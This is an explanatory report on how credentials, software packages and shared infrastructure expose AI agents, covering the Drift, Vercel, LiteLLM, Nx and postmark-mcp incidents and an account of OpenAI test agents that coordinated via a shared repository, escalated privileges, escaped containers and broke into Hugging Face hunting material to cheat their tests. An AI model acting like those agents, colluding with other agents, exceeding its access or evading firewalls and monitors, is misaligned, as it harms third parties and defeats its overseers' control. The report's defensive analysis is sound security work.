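If *p* is 2 per cent, this comes to about 18 per cent for ten recipients and 45 per cent for thirty. The 2 per cent is an assumption, and real recipients vary considerably. If one of the ten is a careless supplier with a 20 per cent chance of compromise, the total rises from 18 to 33 per cent. Removing that supplier lowers it to 17 per cent, while removing a careful recipient instead lowers it only to 32 per cent.

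Independence is the weaker assumption, because many recipients rely on the same cloud host or the same identity provider, a service such as Google or Microsoft that checks logins for other services. Suppose each of thirty recipients still has a 2 per cent yearly chance of compromise, including a 1 per cent chance that an attacker takes over their shared identity provider and compromises all thirty at once. Each recipient's risk from other causes is then just over 1 per cent.

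| Thirty recipients, each at 2% a year | Independent | Shared identity provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number compromised per year | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one | 45% | 27% |
| Chance of all thirty | practically zero | 1% |

Sharing a provider lowers the chance of at least one compromise in a year, so the formula overstates it here. But the worst year is far more damaging, because the owner would have to replace thirty sets of credentials at once, possibly while the attacker controls the logins that staff need for the repair.

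### The Salesloft Drift theft

A supplier that holds tokens for many customers concentrates risk in the same way. In August 2025 an attacker that Google's security researchers track as UNC6395 used Drift's tokens to take data from a large number of companies at once.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, to investigate the break-in. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, and downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. According to Mandiant's final summary, the attacker also searched for secrets and copied some from environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs and often include keys. The attacker then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. CyberScoop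 noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the attacker used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce instances from 8 August until at least 18 August. Some queries counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and others retrieved the records. The attacker exported large volumes of data, then searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Google's researchers believe that these credentials were the main aim. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

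Salesforce's core platform accepted the attacker's requests because they carried genuine tokens. The attack didn't depend on a flaw in that platform, or on prompt injection or any other contact with Drift's language model. Salesloft says Drift's traffic should come only from a published set of network addresses, but 18 of the 20 attacker addresses that Larsen and colleagues list belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. A customer that accepted traffic only from Drift's published addresses would have blocked the Tor requests. However, the attacker had already been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have found a way to send requests from there.

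Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News reported that only 22 companies had publicly confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The true number is hard to establish because some organisations on Google's list may have lost nothing important, and some that lost a great deal may not have disclosed it. The theft also affected companies that weren't Drift customers. Authentic8 (2025) had never used Salesloft, but the incident exposed its contact details through several vendors that had.

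Ending the access took several steps. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed the email theft, revoked the Drift Email tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. By 5 September, when Salesloft took Drift offline, it had also replaced the keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. It couldn't cancel API keys, which are fixed passwords for software, so customers who had connected Drift with them had to cancel each one in the service that had issued it. Drift came back online on 16 September.

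None of these steps could recover the exported records. Customers also had to search their own Salesforce data for passwords and keys that the attacker might have found, and replace each one.

### Vercel and an application its employee connected

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed a break-in through Context.ai. Unlike Drift's customers, who had chosen to connect Drift, Vercel had never hired Context.ai. Context.ai had launched an office suite in June 2025 in which AI agents built documents and could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings apparently let an individual employee grant those permissions in the company's Google Workspace.

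Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware on a Context.ai machine in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment, informed one customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also stolen some users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the environment would not by itself have cancelled any tokens already copied from it.

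Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker used the access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then reached Vercel's internal systems. The attacker listed and decrypted environment variables belonging to a limited number of customers. The customers had not marked these variables as sensitive, a setting that prevents anyone from reading a variable's value back. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million. Vercel warned customers that deleting their accounts would not be enough, because a stolen key might still give access to the customers' own systems. It declared the incident closed on 16 October, six months later.

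The two companies agree on the main chain of events, but Context.ai stresses Vercel's permissive settings, while Vercel stresses the compromise of Context.ai. Both factors mattered. In terms of the formula, Vercel didn't know its own *n*. Requiring an administrator to approve each new connected application would have given its security staff a chance to refuse this one, or at least record it. Vercel's customers were worse off because they couldn't know what its employees had connected.

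### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies are now weighing this risk against the benefits of outside oversight. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every company building the most advanced models give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether models and their training processes are aligned with human intentions. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

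Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on 15 October. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

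OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research gets a team of six for four months, and Transluce gets six weeks. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although such checks were a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. Mowshowitz's criticism seems fair, although OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase.

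Access from inside does let evaluators find things they would otherwise miss. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it sent requests to the model over a network, through an API, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. Such testing can reveal a good deal about a model but little about how the company supervises it. By contrast, METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had also let the two organisations examine internal records of its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

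In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. Adding evaluators would help, but each one would be another authorised recipient.

Six more accounts probably add little exposure. If 600 employees already had similar access, six evaluators would add 1 per cent to the number of accounts an attacker could target. An attacker can use an account even if its owner is honest. But because the evaluators work on Anthropic's computers, an intruder in METR's own network wouldn't automatically reach Anthropic's systems.

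The information evaluators take back with them is a bigger concern. Unpublished notes on the holes in a monitoring system would be very useful to an attacker. METR has had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole an API key for public models in the first and probed METR's public-facing infrastructure in the second. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, a serious breach there could expose both companies at once, much as a breach at a shared identity provider would.

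Staff also need to know what they may tell an evaluator. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no more detail. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Anthropic's rule looks easier to follow. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories.

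A company can reduce the exposure further, though this usually weakens the oversight. It could let evaluators read its most sensitive documents in a supervised room, on a machine with no network connection, and check their notes before they leave. This limits copying to what a person can remember or write down, but it also lets the company see what interests the evaluators and delay their notes. METR can't currently see model architecture, so even this restricted access might be an improvement there.

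With query-only access, evaluators send prompts or analysis programs and receive the results, while the model and the underlying records stay where they are. A thief who gets into the evaluators' files finds only those results. But the company chooses which records the queries cover, and an evaluator may not notice if some are missing.

Shorter grants give an attacker less time to use an evaluator's account. If the risk is constant and the yearly chance of compromise is *p*, the chance during a fraction *t* of a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ. At 2 per cent a year, a four-month grant carries a risk of about 0.7 per cent and a six-week grant about 0.2 per cent. Ending the grant doesn't remove anything the evaluators have copied, and they may no longer be available when the next incident happens.

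Short grants therefore suit a test of one model better than a check on whether a company keeps its own rules, because the check requires seeing ordinary records over a long period. Continuing access on company computers, with query-only access to the models, seems better for such a check. Findings about weaknesses in monitoring would still need separate handling. The company and the evaluators could agree to delay publication for a fixed period long enough to repair the fault, after which the evaluators may publish whether or not the company has repaired it.

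## Software dependencies: code that runs with the agent's authority

The support company can list the contractors and suppliers it has given access to, but probably not the people who can change the code its agents run. Developers build most programs from packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish on public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Anyone who can publish a new version of a package can run code on the machines that install it, even without an account on them.

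### How a component gets its authority

An operating system gives a running program, or process, the permissions of the user account that started it. When the refunds agent loads the package that formats its emails, the package's code becomes part of the agent's process. The operating system doesn't distinguish the company's code from the package's, so the package can read the agent's files, open network connections and copy the payments token, none of which it needs to do to format an email. Many packages also run a script during installation, before the agent starts.

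Other components get their authority in slightly different ways.

- *Tool servers* on the agent's machine are separate processes, but they usually share its user account.
- *Skills* are text files that describe how to do a task with the agent's tools. They have authority because the model follows them. As Pirch and colleagues point out, a skill can also bundle its own programs, which arrive on the machine with it.
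- *Model proxies* pass an agent's requests on to the suppliers of language models. A proxy needs a key for each supplier, and it handles every prompt and answer.

Packages also need other packages, known as transitive dependencies. Suppose the email package needs three others, and each of those needs four more. By choosing one package, the company installs 16. If two people can publish each package, 32 people can change the code inside the refunds agent. Anyone who controls the software those people use to test and release their work can change it too.

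The formula for authorised recipients also applies to packages. If an attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance of hijacking a given package in a year, an agent with 200 packages has an 18 per cent chance of at least one hijack, the same as for ten recipients at 2 per cent each. But the formula assumes that hijacks are independent, which is especially doubtful for packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers' machines, and attackers use the tokens to put malware into more packages.

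Harmful code can reach an agent because an honest developer made a mistake, because an attacker hijacked an honest developer's package, or because the publisher was dishonest. There are documented cases of all three.

### A flaw in honest code: mcp-remote

Early MCP applications could often connect only to tool servers on the same machine. The npm package mcp-remote let them use remote servers by relaying messages. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-6514, that let a remote server run commands on the user's machine.

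1. The user adds the server's address to the application's settings, and mcp-remote connects to it.
2. The server requires a login and sends back the address of its login page.
3. To show the page in a browser, mcp-remote passes the address to another package, called `open`. On Windows, `open` puts the address into a command for PowerShell, the system's command language.
4. PowerShell treats part of the address as a command and runs it.

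The software first converted the address to a standard web format, which disrupted most commands by encoding their spaces. JFrog's researchers got around this by replacing "http" at the start of the address with a made-up prefix. In Howard and colleagues' terms, PowerShell was an eval function, and mcp-remote passed it untrusted text.

The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. JFrog rated its severity 9.6 out of 10. On macOS and Linux, the researchers could start programs but had little control over what those programs did. The attack worked only if the user connected to a malicious or hijacked server, or used an unencrypted connection on a network where the attacker could intercept it.

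RedGem's *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads* (2025) is a weak source for the number of users because it reposts a news story and gives a download count, which usually includes repeat and automated downloads. JFrog reported no thefts. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the official record of the flaw, listed its exploitation status as "none" on 9 July 2025, the day JFrog published the details. That was too early to show whether attackers would use them.

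### A hijacked release: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package and model proxy that lets a program call models from many suppliers in the same way. Users install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that stole credentials. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. Python's standard installer, pip, is a Python program, so installing 1.82.8 with pip was enough to trigger the theft.

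According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines and anything in environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) advised anyone who had installed and run the software to replace every credential the software could access.

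Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, published the next day, gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI later reported 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the best, since it runs the registry and had nine days to check them. FutureSearch's count works out at about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 780, against a normal rate of roughly 1,700 for all versions together. On either count, about half of LiteLLM's installations took whatever version was newest. Many of these would have been automated builds that fetch the package repeatedly, so the number of affected organisations must be far smaller than the number of downloads.

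The attackers reached LiteLLM through a compromised security scanner called Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version. All the build steps shared one environment, so the compromised scanner could read LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials, which were stored there. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the theft to a campaign that began with Trivy on 19 March and reached Telnyx, another Python package, on 27 March. A company whose agent used LiteLLM therefore depended on Trivy's security, even if it had never installed Trivy itself.

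Many users also got LiteLLM indirectly, through agent frameworks and tool servers. FutureSearch looked up all 2,337 PyPI packages that listed LiteLLM as a direct dependency and checked which versions of it each one accepted.

| Versions of LiteLLM accepted | Packages | Share | Could install a malicious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| Any above a minimum | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
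| A range that included 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 383 | 16% | Yes |
| A range that excluded them | 74 | 3% | No |
| One safe version | 209 | 9% | No |

The 88 per cent is the share of packages that could have installed a malicious version, not a count of infections. An infection also required someone to install the package or update its dependencies while the malicious versions were available, and some of the 2,054 packages may have hardly any users. However, FutureSearch didn't trace packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package, so it missed some of the exposure.

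### A dishonest publisher: postmark-mcp

Postmark, an email delivery company, publishes an MCP server that lets agents send email. It had put the code on GitHub but not on npm. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer with no connection to Postmark copied the code and uploaded it to npm as postmark-mcp on 15 September 2025. Postmark says fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every email an agent sent, giving the developer a hidden copy.

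The package had 1,643 downloads, including some of the harmless versions. Koi, the security firm that discovered the theft, estimated that the developer was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed 1,500 downloads a week, with a fifth of them in active use and each user sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi, which sells a product that blocks such packages, called this estimate a guess.

Koi warned about tools that behave well for months before turning malicious. The postmark-mcp package turned malicious after two days, so its users can't have relied on a long record and probably trusted the name. The name was false from the first upload, although nobody outside knows whether the developer had already planned the theft. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but did delete the package from npm. Deletion prevents new installations, but existing copies keep running. OSV's *Malicious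 code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025) is dated 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared.

An agent had little chance of noticing, because the tool added the extra address after the model had chosen the recipient and text, and the email arrived as normal.

### Nx and the AI tools already on the machine

OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) includes the maintainers' timeline of the attack on Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about six million installations a week. On 21 August 2025, the maintainers added an automated check that printed the title of each proposed code change and, by mistake, ran any command the title contained. Someone pointed this out publicly that evening, and the maintainers removed the check from the main version of the code the next day. An older branch still contained it, and on 24 August an attacker used that branch to steal the token for publishing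 Nx on npm.

On 26 August, the attacker published eight malicious versions, numbered 20.9.0 to 20.12.0 and 21.5.0 to 21.8.0. They were available for up to four hours and twelve minutes. Malicious versions of two related packages stayed available for almost twelve hours, until the next morning.

The malware ran during installation. It looked for AI command-line tools such as Claude and Gemini and prompted them in ordinary English to search for text and configuration files and write a list of their locations. It then uploaded the results and any credentials it had collected to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The security firm Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files, according to BeyondMachines.

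The malware already had the user's permissions, so the AI tools probably gave it little extra access. But the attacker did not have to write a search program, and a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss a prompt asking for a list of files. This technique would be more dangerous against an agent with permissions on other systems. For example, a malicious package on the support host could prompt the refunds agent to pay someone without having to find the payments token.

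Some victims had no projects that used Nx. They had installed the Nx extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, and the extension fetched the latest version of Nx when they opened the editor, just to check its version number.

### Counting malicious skills

According to Pirch and colleagues, marketplaces offer more than a million skills for agents like OpenClaw. They also cite a February 2026 report by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found hundreds of malicious skills. That number includes only the malicious skills that were discovered, so it doesn't show what share of all skills are malicious.

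Scanning skills is harder than scanning packages. A package's code determines what it does, but a skill only describes how to reach a goal. The model selects which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different calls with a different model or conversation. Legitimate skills can also look suspicious. For example, a skill for publishing a website may include instructions to read a cloud password and send it to an outside server, because that is how logging in to a cloud service works.

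Even a good scanner can therefore produce a very misleading percentage. Suppose a marketplace has a million skills, 1,000 of them malicious. A scanner catches 90 per cent of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

$$0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 0.02 \times 999{,}000 = 900 + 19{,}980 = 20{,}880$$

In this invented example, the scanner flags about 2.1 per cent of the marketplace, although only 0.1 per cent is malicious, and 96 per cent of the flagged skills are not malicious. False alarms are a problem in any search for something rare. A published percentage is therefore more credible if the researchers inspected a random sample of the flagged skills by hand. It also matters whether they counted malicious skills or merely risky ones, since a skill that exposes a password through carelessness isn't evidence of an attack.

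### Pinning versions and waiting before updates

An owner can pin a package, which means installing one exact version until somebody deliberately changes it. A lock file pins every package in a program, including transitive dependencies, and records a hash of each one, which is a fingerprint that changes if the package's contents change. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the proxy with its dependencies, because the build pinned those dependencies to exact versions.

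A lock file covers only the program it belongs to. The Nx editor extension ignored the lock files in users' projects because it fetched Nx for its own use. A published library's lock file also doesn't help the library's users, who get whatever dependency versions the library accepts. Library developers have a good reason to accept a wide range, because two libraries that require different versions of LiteLLM may be impossible to install together. So the owner of the finished agent has to lock the versions.

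Pinning also only postpones the decision about when to update. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than, for example, three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and Nx, which the registries removed within twelve hours, but it would not have protected anyone who installed the malicious version of postmark-mcp on its fourth day.

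If everyone waited three days to install new releases, fewer users would be there to notice malware. In the LiteLLM attack, a mistake by the attackers caused version 1.82.8 to start copies of itself until the machine ran out of resources. FutureSearch credits this mistake with exposing the attack, and users then sent PyPI thirteen reports, the first 79 minutes after the upload. But PyPI also works with security researchers who routinely scan new releases and can find malware without waiting for victims. A cooldown therefore seems worthwhile for most owners, though it would work less well against malware that scanners miss.

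The most serious objection to both measures is that they can delay security fixes. An owner who had pinned mcp-remote at version 0.1.15 kept the flaw, and delay became more dangerous once JFrog had published instructions for exploiting it. PyPI accepts this objection and recommends combining a cooldown with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

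This largely answers the objection, because most releases don't fix a security flaw and can wait. But attackers may try to exploit the exception, for instance by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. An owner should therefore require an independent advisory before skipping the cooldown, and have someone read the changes if the package handles credentials. Fixes that developers release without an advisory will still arrive late.

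### Signed provenance and inventories

Signed provenance is a cryptographic statement of which source code and which build system produced a package. Nx's normal releases included it, so the maintainers could tell that the malicious versions, which lacked it, had not come from their normal release process. But as Strumpflohner points out in *S1ngularity*, npm still let people install the unsigned versions. Provenance can block such versions only if the installer rejects packages without it.

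PyPI also encourages developers to use Trusted Publishers, which replaces a permanent publishing token with a short-lived one that the registry issues to an approved build system. LiteLLM and Nx both adopted this approach after their attacks. FutureSearch claims it would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, but that seems too strong because the compromised scanner was already running inside LiteLLM's build system. If the publishing step had still shared the scanner's environment, the attacker might have obtained a short-lived token there and used it immediately. Nx now also requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor, which would make such an attack much harder.

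Provenance can't reveal bad intentions. The developer of postmark-mcp could have truthfully signed every version as coming from their own repository, so a user would have had to notice that the repository didn't belong to Postmark.

A component inventory lists the packages and versions on each system. It shortens the search after an attack, but doesn't block one. LiteLLM's users had to search their build logs for the two bad versions, and LiteLLM published scripts to help them. A company with a current inventory could have looked up which of its systems had either version.

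An inventory drawn from a project's lock file would have missed the copy of Nx that the editor extension installed, and Koi says companies' inventories typically omit MCP servers. The support company should list those servers, along with skills, editor extensions and the contents of any package proxy, a local store of packages like the one involved in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. The Nx maintainers warned companies to delete the malicious versions from such stores, which could keep supplying them after npm had removed the originals.

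### Separate processes with separate secrets

All these measures are meant to keep bad code out or find it quickly. An owner can also limit what the code can reach by running each component in its own process, under its own user account, with only the credentials it needs. The support company could run its email formatter without network access or tokens. The formatter would receive text and return text, and a hijacked version would have no token to steal and no direct way to send anything out. It could still alter the email, perhaps by changing a link.

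LiteLLM is rebuilding its release system along these lines. Dholakia and Jaff plan separate environments for security scans, publishing and two kinds of test, so that a compromised scanner can no longer read the publishing credentials. This takes more machinery to set up and maintain. Separating every package would be impractical for an agent with 200 of them, so it makes sense to start with those that handle outsiders' text and those that run near valuable credentials.

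Separation helps least when a component needs dangerous access to do its job. A model proxy has to hold the suppliers' keys, and an email tool has to read the emails it sends. Confining postmark-mcp to its own process would have protected the payments token but not the emails. A firewall that let the tool contact only Postmark's servers wouldn't have blocked the hidden copies, because they went out through Postmark as part of ordinary messages. To stop them, the company would have needed a check outside the tool that compared each email's recipients with those the agent had chosen.

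## How a compromise spreads between agents that share infrastructure

Separate processes limit what a hijacked package can reach inside one agent. But an attacker who takes over a whole agent can often use it to get into others, which is called lateral movement. For example, the orders agent on the support host can't make payments, but an attacker who controls it may find a way into the refunds agent and make payments from there.

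### Five routes from one agent to another

The simplest way for a compromise to spread is through a shared service account, which is one used by programs rather than people. If all three support agents use one account for the customer database, an attacker who takes over any of them gets all the access that the three need between them. The database also logs every request under the same name, so staff can't tell which agent made it. Giving each agent its own account closes this route. The drawback is mostly extra administration, since someone has to decide what each agent needs and issue, renew and cancel three credentials instead of one.

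Shared memory and files are another route. If the orders agent can write to the customer notes, an attacker who controls that agent can plant an instruction there for the refunds agent, just as a customer can. The company could give each agent a private store, but the refunds agent would then no longer see that a customer had complained twice unless a person or another program passed that on. Making the notes read-only for the refunds agent wouldn't help, because reading them is enough for a prompt injection.

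Agents may also trust each other's messages. Suppose the orders agent reports that a parcel is lost and the customer is owed £40. If the refunds agent pays on that basis, an attacker who controls the orders agent can get refunds without access to the payments token. A digital signature would prove which agent sent the message, but a hijacked agent can sign a false one. It is safer for the refunds agent to accept only fixed fields, such as an order number and an amount, and for ordinary code to check the loss against the courier's records. This adds a lookup to every refund, and the agents can no longer sort out cases that don't fit those fields.

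On a shared network, an attacker can use one compromised agent to connect to open ports on other agents and services, including administration ports. Firewall rules can restrict each agent to a list of destinations, but someone has to maintain the lists, and a missing entry can stop an agent from working. The rules also fail if a permitted service forwards requests to a forbidden one.

The last route is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and processes. Many owners run agents in containers, which give each program its own view of the machine's files and processes. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, so a kernel flaw may let an attacker break out of one container and into all the others. A virtual machine gives each agent its own kernel, so an attacker would also have to break the software that keeps the virtual machines apart, which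 usually offers fewer ways in. Virtual machines use more memory than containers and generally take longer to start, which becomes significant for a company that runs thousands of short tasks a day.

### How much separate credentials reduce the damage

Suppose twenty agents use 100 resources, such as databases and mailboxes, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of compromising any given agent in a year. If all the agents share one credential that opens everything, a single compromise exposes all 100 resources. For *n* agents, *R* resources and a yearly chance *p*, the expected number of resources exposed in a year is

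$$R\,[1-(1-p)^n] = 100 \times (1-0.99^{20}) \approx 18.2$$

Now suppose each agent has its own credential for *k* = 5 resources, and no two agents use the same resource. The expected number is

$$n\,p\,k = 20 \times 0.01 \times 5 = 1$$

The chance that an attacker compromises at least one agent is 18 per cent whether the agents share credentials or have separate ones. Separate credentials cut the damage from the first compromise from 100 resources to 5.

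The calculation assumes that a compromise exposes everything the credential gives access to, that all resources matter equally, and that each counts once a year. It also assumes that the attacker can't move from one agent to another and that compromises are independent. The last two assumptions are the most doubtful.

If the agents run on one host, for example, an attacker who compromises one of them might take over the host and gain all twenty credentials.

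| Arrangement | Expected resources exposed per year |
|---|---|
| One shared credential | 18.2 |
| Separate credentials, no spread | 1.0 |
| Separate credentials, 10% chance of taking over the host | 2.9 |
| Separate credentials, 50% chance of taking over the host | 10.0 |

With an even chance of spreading through the host, separate credentials lose more than half of their advantage.

Separate credentials can lose their advantage when compromises are not independent. Suppose the only threat is a hijacked package that all twenty agents run, so an attacker compromises either all of them or none. The expected number is then 1 per cent of 100, or 1, whether or not the agents share a credential. Separate credentials therefore help most against attacks that hit one agent at a time, such as an instruction planted in one customer's email.

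### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spread through shared infrastructure with no outside attacker directing them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own container and no direct internet access, but the containers could all reach Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog, and many of them logged in to it with the same credential.

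OpenAI traced the trouble back to the spring in its technical report on the incident. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the repository asking for a file it couldn't find. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the repository as a message board. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the shared credential gave them the access they needed.

In late June, agents used a flaw in the repository to become its administrators. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the repository unavailable, and the staff who investigated found the compromise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

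OpenAI rebuilt the repository, removed the shared credential from new workloads, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt repository and started a new message board there. Separate credentials would not have prevented the new board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents could post with only the permissions needed to install packages, and that Artifactory doesn't isolate one user's activity from another's.

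According to Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the main board. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents readily took instructions from each other. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

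These numbers are approximate. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data lacked a small part of the activity. The count of messages should be fairly accurate, since it comes from a copy of the board.

The agents thought Hugging Face might hold material that would help them cheat on their tests. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the others. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets.

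They then spread further through Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to OpenAI, they collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging. A single credential for the company's access management tool let them list about 54 destinations, including clusters, which are groups of machines that software runs as one system. They went from one worker to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports roughly 17,600 actions over five days, including 7,677 on 11 July.

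The agents did little damage to customers compared with the access they had. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. They could have taken more, so the damage was limited by what they were looking for rather than by any separation inside Hugging Face.

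Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, though OpenAI says this played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 19 July, some of them used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of its host machine. That day, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the shared repository, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI also reports access that day to tokens for its secrets store, its cloud identity service and its build system.

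### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes closing the code paths that gave the intruder its first access, rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing the affected credentials. The company also tightened the rules on what its clusters will run. It didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after alerts about its own infrastructure.

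OpenAI then stopped the tests, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Its later changes addressed more of the routes between agents. It removed Artifactory from that research environment, which closed the shared store and the path to the internet through it. It also required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, so that agents were no longer separated only by containers.

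OpenAI is adding two independent layers of network restrictions, one around each sandbox and one around the cluster. These should help prevent failures like the one in July, when the firewall blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet and the agent got out through the repository instead. OpenAI also plans to train models to be more robust to messages from unverified sources. This is the least certain of the changes because it depends on how a model behaves rather than on what it can reach.

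OpenAI is also extending the automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning. It claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its detection of this behaviour, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitors would catch a different kind of attack.

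### Data that crossed between Asana's customers

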